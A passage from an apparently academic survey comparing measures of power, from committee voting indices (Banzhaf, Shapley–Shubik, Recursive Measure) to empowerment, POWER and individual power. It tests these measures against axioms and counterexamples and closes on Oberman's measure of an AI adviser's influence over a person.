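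A new veto can favour some existing members over others if members' votes are related, although Felsenthal and Machover argued in a 1998 book that no reasonable mechanism could have this effect. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) describes both indices as probabilities of being decisive, under different assumptions. The Banzhaf measure assumes that members vote independently. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that they all have the same probability of voting yes, which varies from motion to motion and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the second assumption, Dina's support is a sign that the motion is popular, so Carla is more likely to support it too and Ana needs Ben less. The ratio between Ana and Ben should therefore change, and the move from 4 to 5 is correct for a committee whose members tend to agree. The requirement is convincing only if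 members vote independently.

### Credit for outcomes nobody could have changed alone

Neither index credits a member when the result would have been the same without their vote. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, object that when three members vote unanimously under majority rule, nobody is decisive, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody helped cause the result. Dahl's formula had the same difficulty when Jones's mother would have made him read the book anyway.

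Their Recursive Measure gives a member partial credit. For each possible combination of votes, the score is:

- 1 if the member is decisive;
- 0 if the member voted for the losing side;
- otherwise, the member's average score across all the combinations in which one person on the winning side changes their vote without changing the result.

In a 3–0 vote, any one of the three members could switch and leave a 2–1 majority. A given member is decisive in two of the three resulting votes, so that member's score for the 3–0 vote is 2/3. Averaging over all eight combinations of votes gives each member a Recursive Measure of 2/3, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 1/2.

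*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) compares this measure with the two older ones on five requirements about members with a veto. Two limit how much power a bloc can gain by merging. Two set a minimum power for a member with a veto, relative to the power of a dictator, who decides every motion alone. The fifth is a revised added-blocker requirement. Each requirement has a counterpart for members whose support alone is enough to pass a motion.

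| Requirement | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc made up only of members with a veto has no more power than they had in total | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The same holds if just one member of the bloc has a veto | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| If all $k$ members of a winning coalition have a veto, each has at least $1/k$ of a dictator's power | Fails | Passes | Passes |
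| Any member with a veto in a winning coalition of $k$ has at least that much | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Revised added-blocker requirement | Passes | Fails | Passes |

All four of the Banzhaf failures occur in a committee of three that requires unanimity. Each member is decisive with probability 1/4, which is less than 1/3 of a dictator's power. If the three merge, the bloc decides everything and has a measure of 1, but their separate measures add up to only 3/4. The Recursive Measure gives each member 5/12, which exceeds 1/3, for a total of 5/4. The Shapley–Shubik index fails the second requirement in the committee of Ana, Ben and Carla. If Ana and Ben merge, they control every decision and score 1, but their separate indices, 2/3 and 1/6, add up to only 5/6.

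The Recursive Measure's perfect score overstates the support for it. The two requirements about merging rely on sums of separate members' power, which are hard to interpret when the measure is a probability. Abizadeh and Vetta also revised the added-blocker requirement before applying it. The original compares members' total power, and their measure fails it. In the example with Dina, the ratio of Ana's total power to Ben's rises from about 2.35 to 2.58. The revised version separates power exercised by voting yes from power exercised by voting no, and requires only that the ratio of yes-power stay the same when a blocker is added, as it does in the example, where it stays at 2.

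The reason given for the change is that a veto makes it harder to pass motions but not to defeat them, so it can do more harm to a member whose influence comes mainly from helping to pass them. The change makes no difference for the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures, because they always assign equal power to voting yes and voting no. It matters only for a measure that gives partial credit. Someone who thinks of power as the ability to change a result may also doubt that partial credit is justified, since no single member could have changed a 3–0 vote.

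### Influence and prizes

Machover argues that the results conflict because the indices formalise two different ideas, which he and Felsenthal call I-power and P-power. I-power is a member's influence over whether a motion passes, and P-power is the member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves.

A town council voting on a bypass is a case of I-power. Everyone gets the road or goes without it, however they voted. The ballot can be secret, and the members need not bargain. Parties dividing ministries in a coalition government are closer to P-power. They have to bargain and make binding agreements, and one party's gain is another's loss. Shares that add up to 1 make more sense for the ministries, whose number is fixed, than for the bypass vote, where total influence depends on the voting rule.

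On this view, the Banzhaf measure captures I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index captures P-power, so a requirement that is reasonable for one may be wrong for the other. Machover says that most writers on the subject confused the two kinds of power, and that he and Felsenthal were "among the sinners", most lamentably in their 1995 paper. That paper treated the Banzhaf index as if it were a share of some fixed quantity. They later endorsed the absolute Banzhaf measure, which satisfies both requirements that had counted against the Banzhaf index. They also rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence because it fails the added-blocker requirement.

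Felsenthal and Machover trace the confusion partly to the order in which the ideas became known. The statistician Lionel Penrose published what is essentially the Banzhaf measure in 1946, treating voting power as a matter of probability, but his paper was largely forgotten. Shapley and Shubik's index came from the theory of how players divide the proceeds of cooperation, and later writers assumed that all voting power was a share of such proceeds. In 1978, for instance, Michael Laver criticised a version of the Banzhaf index for giving a full point to every party able to destroy a coalition, because he thought such parties should split the profits. R. J. Johnston, who had used the index, responded by dividing each point among the decisive parties. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the resulting Johnston index has no coherent justification, because it corrects a measure of influence for a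 problem that exists only when there is a prize to share.

The distinction does not always determine which formula to use. As the example with Dina showed, the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence if members' votes are related. Machover accepts this, but says the index then no longer measures power under the voting rule alone, because it assumes that members behave like clones. Choosing between the two formulas for influence therefore means choosing an assumption about the other voters.

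### When more votes really do bring less power

Holler and Napel question whether a good measure must always satisfy local monotonicity. They point out that if local monotonicity were the main aim, we could use the number of votes as the measure. It automatically satisfies local monotonicity, dominance, donation and bloc, but it is a poor guide to power. With votes of 49, 49 and 2 and a quota of 51, any two members can pass a motion, so the member with 2 votes has as much influence as the others.

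Some defend measures that can give a member with more votes less power than one with fewer, such as Holler's Public Good Index. It counts only the winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. With votes of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a quota of 51, the member with 20 votes belongs to two such coalitions and each member with 15 belongs to three, so the index gives them 8/60 and 12/60 respectively. The Banzhaf measure gives the member with 20 votes more power, 5/16 compared with 3/16 for each member with 15.

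The Public Good Index fails the local monotonicity, dominance, donation and bloc postulates. So does the Deegan–Packel index, which also counts only coalitions without unnecessary members and divides a prize equally within each. Holler and Napel argue that coalitions with unnecessary members form through luck or shared preferences, so they should not count towards power. Machover finds this reasoning incoherent because nobody has a reason to exclude unnecessary members if the result is a public good that people can share without getting less of it.

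A more persuasive reason for allowing reversals is that votes are not a member's only resource. A party in the political centre can be pivotal more often than a slightly larger party at the edge, because it is rarely the most or the least enthusiastic about a proposal. *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) gives an extreme case. A large right-wing party can pass a motion with any one of three small left-wing parties, and the three small parties can also pass one together. Suppose the small parties always vote together against the large one, supporting half of all motions and opposing the other half. The left then wins every time, and each small party is always decisive, while the large party never is, even though it has the best position under the rules.

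Laruelle and Valenciano show that dominance cannot be violated if the probability of each combination of votes depends only on how many members vote yes. Both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik assumptions meet this condition. Dominance is therefore a reasonable requirement for power under the voting rule alone, but not for power given how members actually vote, which raises the dispute over preferences again.

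### Being decisive and getting one's way

Laruelle and Valenciano also separate decisiveness from success, the probability that the result matches a member's vote. If everyone votes at random, success is $1/2 + \beta'_i/2$, as Penrose had already stated, so either quantity determines the other. When voting is not random, the two can differ widely. For example, Dahl's chameleon always votes with the majority, so it always succeeds, but it need not influence anyone.

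A voter's success and decisiveness can move in opposite directions. Laruelle and Valenciano consider a committee of three under majority rule. The probability that the first and third members vote yes and the second votes no is 9/16, and each of the other seven combinations has probability 1/16. If the second member starts copying the first, the first member's success rises from 7/8 to 1, but their decisiveness falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

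It seems odd that gaining a loyal follower should reduce a member's power. The fall occurs because decisiveness depends on whether the result would change if that member changed their vote while all the other votes stayed the same. A loyal follower would change their vote too, and the result would then change. The bloc requirement avoids this by treating the merger as a change in the rules that gives the member both votes.

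Laruelle and Valenciano show that success and decisiveness both satisfy the donation and bloc requirements, whatever the probabilities of the different combinations of votes. Because two quantities with such different meanings satisfy them, Laruelle and Valenciano doubt that these requirements can show which one measures power. They make an exception for the condition that, when a bill must pass two chambers, the second chamber should not reverse the ranking of two members of the first. Decisiveness satisfies this condition whenever the chambers vote independently, but success needs a further assumption. The added-blocker requirement is related but stricter, with the new veto-holding member acting as a second chamber of one.

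Their doubt applies less to the Banzhaf index, which the donation and bloc requirements do rule out as a measure of a member's influence. But we cannot use these requirements to decide whether to measure influence, success or a share of a prize. Laruelle and Valenciano recommend making that decision before forming expectations about how the measure should behave.

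## Whether the requirements can be met together

The table applies the main requirements, except those specific to committees, to four formulas. Reachability here means the discounted sum over all states, and individual power has an exponent $\zeta$ above 1.

| Requirement | Empowerment | POWER | Reachability | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra options never lower power | Yes: old choices remain | Yes: old policies remain | Yes: no best chance falls | Only if people can ignore options they don't want |
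| New options always raise power | No: some new prize wheels add nothing | Yes, if no region of state rewards has zero probability | No: misses the ability to avoid an outcome | Only if the option helps with a listed goal |
| Near-duplicates add little | No: any distinguishable result counts | Yes, if their rewards are closely related | No: each state counts fully | Only if they form one goal |
| Sure outcomes beat gambles | No: trains and ferries tie | Yes with uniform rewards, a tie with one-town goals | No: a tie | Yes |
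| Needs no information about goals | Yes | No: needs a goal distribution | Yes: needs only a list of states | No: needs a list of goals |
| Useless influence does not count | No: seven switches beat four doors | Yes, if useless details carry no rewards | No: counts every state | Yes, if the list leaves it out |
| Splitting an outcome by chance changes nothing | Yes | No, if each part gets its own reward | Yes for the sum, no for the average | No, if each part becomes a goal |
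| An equal delay keeps the order | No, with a fixed horizon | Yes with independent uniform rewards | Yes | Yes |
| The time scale never reverses a ranking | No | No | No | No |
| Allows for mistakes | No | Only in the version for limited planners | No | Yes, given a model of behaviour |
| Unused power counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No formula meets every requirement. POWER and individual power fail few requirements outright, but many of their passes depend on which goals we include. Some of the requirements are incompatible, so even a better formula could not fill all the gaps.

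### A conflict between three requirements

Three of the requirements cannot all hold for a complete ranking:

- **Neutrality:** two people who each face a single sure outcome have equal power, whatever the outcomes are.
- **Strict monotonicity:** a genuinely new option always raises power.
- **Invariance to refinement:** describing an outcome in more detail does not change who has more power.

Suppose one traveller's only train goes to the coast, $x$, and another's only train goes to the capital, $y$. By neutrality they have equal power. The capital's hotel has two rooms, and guests choose between them. A finer description therefore replaces $y$ with two outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Writing $P$ for power, we get

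$$P(\{y_1,y_2\}) > P(\{y_1\}) = P(\{x\}).$$

The first step uses strict monotonicity and the second uses neutrality. Together they imply that the traveller to the capital now has more power than the traveller to the coast. But only the description has changed, so by invariance to refinement the two travellers should still have equal power.

If we reject the first description because it left out a choice, we give up invariance and treat one description as correct. But the finer description also leaves out choices, such as which chair to sit in, and the coast could be described in more detail too. Somebody has to decide how much detail to include, and the ranking of the two travellers depends on that decision.

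If we give up neutrality, we can give goals different weights. Let the coast and the capital each have a weight of 1, with the capital's weight divided equally between its rooms, and let a person's score be the total weight of the outcomes they can secure. The traveller to the capital then scores 1 under both descriptions, and being able to choose a room scores more than being confined to one. However, someone confined to room 1 scores 1/2 while someone confined to the coast scores 1, although neither can change where they are.

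Giving up completeness leaves a partial ordering. Ranking by containment puts $\{y_1,y_2\}$ above $\{y_1\}$ and leaves the two travellers unranked under either description. A weaker form of neutrality still holds, because relabelling the outcomes in both situations at once does not change how they compare. Oberman starts from an ordering of this kind and adds numbers only afterwards. He claims that all monotone measures agree on the pairs that the ordering ranks and disagree only on the rest. This is true if a tie counts as agreement. For example, when the fair added a wheel with a slightly better chance of the blue prize, POWER rose and empowerment stayed the same.

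Strict monotonicity is the hardest of the three requirements to give up. Without it, the other two imply that $\{y_1,y_2\}$ gives the same power as $\{x\}$, and therefore the same power as $\{y_1\}$. The same argument applies to any number of rooms, so a guest who could choose among a thousand rooms would have no more power than a guest locked in one.

A narrower repair applies invariance only to details that chance decides. All three requirements can then hold together for one-step choices. We first rank situations by empowerment, because splitting an outcome by chance does not change empowerment. We break ties by the expected utility of the best choice when utilities are random, drawn independently for each outcome $s$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/q_s$. Here $q$ is the forecast that minimises the largest divergence in the second formula for empowerment.

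If chance splits an outcome into two equally likely parts, each part has half the old $q_s$ and so twice the variance. The average of their utilities then has the old variance, so the tie-break does not change. If adding an option leaves empowerment the same, it also leaves $q$ the same. The new option helps with some range of utilities, so the larger set wins the tie-break. The drawback is that any difference in empowerment, however small, outweighs the tie-break, so the board of seven useless switches still ranks above the doors.

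### From axioms to individual power

Heitzig and Potham show how far a list of requirements can determine a formula. Their first six axioms concern a person's capability for one goal:

- **C1:** Capability depends only on the probabilities of the possible future paths, given how everyone behaves.
- **C2:** It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
- **C3:** It is 1 once the person has attained the goal, and less than 1 before that.
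- **C4:** Until then, it depends only on the probabilities of the different capabilities the person might have at the next step.
- **C5:** This dependence is continuous and strictly increasing.
- **C6:** If two states are equally likely to lead to a third, the capability in the third state does not affect how the first two rank.

The last axiom plays the same role as the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about choice under risk. Heitzig and Potham use that theorem to show that, before the goal is attained,

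$$C(s) = F\big(\mathbb{E}\,[\,f(C(s'))\,]\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f$ and $F$ are continuous, increasing functions with $F(f(0)) = 0$ and $F(f(1)) < 1$.

The axioms do not determine $f$ and $F$ any further. Stricter axioms about mixing probabilities might, but Heitzig and Potham think these would be hard to defend outside a theory of rational choice. They choose the simplest functions, $f(x) = x$ and $F(x) = \gamma x$, and call this choice pragmatic. These functions turn capability into a discounted probability.

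The ranking of the trains above the ferries depends partly on this choice, which was made for simplicity. The functions $f(x) = x^2$ and $F(x) = \gamma\sqrt{x}$ also satisfy all six axioms. With them, a goal that depends on a coin toss at the next step has a capability of about $0.71\gamma$ instead of $0.5\gamma$. The ferry passenger has a one-in-two chance of reaching each of four towns, so at $\zeta = 2$ the sum of squared capabilities is $4 \times 0.5\gamma^2 = 2\gamma^2$, the same as for the traveller with two trains. The reliability axiom still holds, because it is about capabilities, not probabilities.

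Seven more axioms concern how to combine the capabilities for different goals.

| Axioms | Requirement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I1–I3 | It does not matter which goal has which capability. A higher capability always raises power. A capability that two situations share does not affect their ranking. | Power is an increasing function of a sum, $\sum_g f(C_g)$ |
| I4 | Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | The same $f$ applies however many goals there are, and $f(0) = 0$ |
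| I5 | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | $f$ is strictly convex |
| I6 | Discounting every capability equally does not change the ranking | $f(x) = \alpha x^\zeta$ with $\alpha > 0$ and $\zeta > 1$ |
| I7 | The power a person has in two independent situations adds up | The outer function is a logarithm |

The function $f$ in this table is different from the one in the formula for capability. The step at I6 uses the fact that only powers, negative powers and logarithms keep sums in the same order when we scale every term. The last two have no finite value at zero, which is the capability for an unreachable goal, so only powers remain. With bits as the unit, the result is the formula for individual power, $\log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^\zeta$.

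In the 2025 version of the measure, Heitzig and Potham reached the same formula less formally. They chose power functions so that a new uncertainty affecting all goals equally, such as a strike that might cancel every train, would not change what the AI system does. They described the logarithm as "somewhat arbitrary".

The logarithm is also the weak point of the later derivation, because I7 conflicts with the other axioms. Suppose a kettle will boil after one step whatever its owner does, and the possible goals are that it has boiled and that it has not. Two such kettles boil at the same moment, so the combined goals in which only one has boiled are unreachable and make no difference. The owner therefore has the same capabilities, and so the same power, with two kettles as with one. But I7 requires the power to double, so it must be zero. The same argument applies to a kettle that takes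 two steps. Yet the owner's capability for the boiled state is lower with the slower kettle, so I2 requires its owner to have less power, which is impossible if both owners have zero power.

The proof in Heitzig and Potham treats the capability for a combined goal as the product of the two separate capabilities. With discounting, this counts the same delay twice. I7 can hold if we ignore delay and all goals concern the final outcome. Otherwise we have to drop I7. Dropping it does not affect how individual power ranks one person's situations, because any increasing function of the sum gives the same ranking.

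### What the list of goals decides

Axioms I1 to I6 are consistent, since the formula satisfies them all. They avoid the conflict over the hotel rooms because they apply to a list of goals that somebody has already chosen. If the list contains "on the coast" and "in the capital", the two travellers have equal power, and being able to choose a room adds none. Strict monotonicity then holds for capabilities but not for options. If the list contains each room instead of the capital, the traveller to the capital gains a bit (ignoring delay), so the ranking depends on how the goals are described.

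Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader. In an appendix they suggest making every state a goal, so that nobody has to choose a list. For a tree of possible states, this gives

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^\zeta \sum_{s'} p(s')^\zeta\, 2^{I(s')},$$

where $p(s')$ is the probability that the person gets to the next state $s'$ when trying to. If we again ignore delay, a traveller whose only train goes to the coast has 1 bit, because the tree contains two states, the station and the coast. A traveller to the capital also has 1 bit if the capital is one final state. If the model adds the two rooms as later states, the same traveller has four attainable states and 2 bits. The list is now automatic, but it still depends on how much detail the model contains. The 2025 paper had already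 warned that goals consisting of single states would not behave well when the model is refined.

The list also determines the results of comparisons that have nothing to do with detail, such as Tarsney's comparison of device E, which eliminates one of three outcomes, with device B, which raises the probability of one of them to 3/5. The table gives the sum inside the logarithm at $\zeta = 2$.

| Goals on the list | Device E | Device B |
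|---|---|---|
| Single outcomes | $3 \times (1/2)^2 = 0.75$ | $3 \times (3/5)^2 = 1.08$ |
| Single outcomes and pairs | $0.75 + 3 \times 1^2 = 3.75$ | $1.08 + 3 \times (4/5)^2 = 3.00$ |

Someone whose goal is a pair is satisfied with either of two outcomes. With E, they can guarantee any pair by eliminating the third outcome, but with B they succeed only four times in five. B therefore gives more power if the list contains only single outcomes, and E gives more if it also contains pairs. Changing the exponent does not help, since both results hold for every $\zeta$ of at least 1.

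Both lists treat the three outcomes alike, so neutrality does not favour either. Neutrality requires us to weight the listed goals equally but leaves open whether pairs belong on the list. If we allowed unequal weights, B would be ahead whenever a pair counted for less than about 31 per cent of a single outcome. Including pairs amounts to assuming that some people are easy to please, and Tarsney showed that a complete ranking needs this information about goals to predict choices.

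### How often the measures disagree

These counterexamples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give some idea of this by simulating random one-step situations. They ranked the 50 states in each of 1,000 environments by empowerment, by goal revelation and by the floor on revelation. The floor stands in for individual power because it ranks states in the same order, apart from a cut-off at zero.

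| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | Not reported |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. If there are no ties, a value of 0.58 means empowerment and the floor rank about 79 per cent of pairs the same way.

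Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share the same best state only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement on the best state when they compare it to a coin flip. Many of the disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation. But agreement was lower in larger environments. With twelve actions and eight outcomes instead of eight and five, the first two correlations in the table fell to 0.70 and 0.56.

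The set-up favours agreement, as the paper points out. Every outcome is a possible goal, so the simulations include nothing like the board of useless switches. Nobody has swapped the results of the person's actions, as happened with the drinks machine that delivered coffee for tea. Adding either feature can reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulations also leave out most other sources of disagreement, because they use a single step, one fixed description and a person who never makes mistakes. They set $\zeta$ to 1, so individual power gives no extra weight to reliable outcomes. The results therefore probably overstate how well the measures would agree in real situations.

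### One concept or several

One reading of the evidence is that power is a single thing that each formula captures imperfectly. Heitzig and Potham take a similar view. They do not try to cover every aspect of power, and they expect their measure to miss some that matter. This is one reason their AI system favours high-scoring actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The positive correlations fit this reading, as does the fact that none of the measures for ideal planners falls when someone gains an option.

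But empowerment and individual power measure different things. If they were imperfect estimates of one quantity, we should be able to explain their disagreements as errors, and in the hall with seven switches neither result is an error. The person has more influence with the switches than without them, but cannot enter any of the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe each of their own quantities as the answer to a separate question.

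This suggests that "power" covers at least four concepts:

- **Influence** is how much of what happens depends on the agent's actions. Empowerment and the absolute Banzhaf measure capture it.
- **Attainment** is how reliably the agent can get particular results. Capability and individual power measure this.
- **Open options** are what make an agent well placed for goals it does not have yet. Containment ranks them directly, and POWER puts a number on them.
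- **Share** is the agent's part of a fixed total, as in P-power.

We can test this reading by checking whether the counterexamples disappear once we separate the concepts, and several do. The switches and the swapped drinks machine give influence without attainment. The trains and the ferries offer equal influence but differ in how reliably the traveller can reach a given town. A committee member who gives votes away can lose influence while gaining a larger share of the total.

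Some conflicts remain even within a single concept. The conflict over the hotel rooms arises within open options, and the one over devices E and B arises within attainment. Under each of the first three concepts, the village called Near ranks above Far on some time scales and below it on others. So much of the disagreement between measures arises because they capture different concepts, but each measure also depends on a description, a time scale or a set of goals that somebody has to supply.

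A defender of a single concept of power could reply that influence nobody can use is not really power. On this view, attainment is the core of power and influence is only a precondition for it. The inequalities that link individual power to empowerment partly support this view. Under their assumptions, someone who could attain most goals must also have influence, but having influence does not guarantee that someone can attain their goals.

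This reply works better for people whose power we want to protect than for agents we are worried about. Oberman studies an AI adviser that can act only through the person who reads its messages, and argues that one definition will not do for both of them. His four conditions on a measure are that it

- does not need a distribution over goals;
- tracks the ability to change outcomes, not luck;
- is zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect, and equals a direct agent's power if the person always complies;
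- allows us to express a person's loss as a single number.

He says that POWER fails the first two and empowerment fails the last. He then defines the person's power as what they can guarantee whatever the adviser says, and the adviser's power as how far it can change what would otherwise happen. The ability to cause damage counts towards the adviser's power, even if the damage serves none of its goals.

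Suppose a driver wants to turn left at every junction but follows the adviser's directions 30 per cent of the time. If the adviser always recommends left, she turns left every time. Individual power holds the adviser's behaviour fixed, so her capability for any given left turn is 1 (ignoring delay). On Oberman's definition she can guarantee only 70 per cent left turns, because the adviser could start recommending right and redirect the other 30 per cent.
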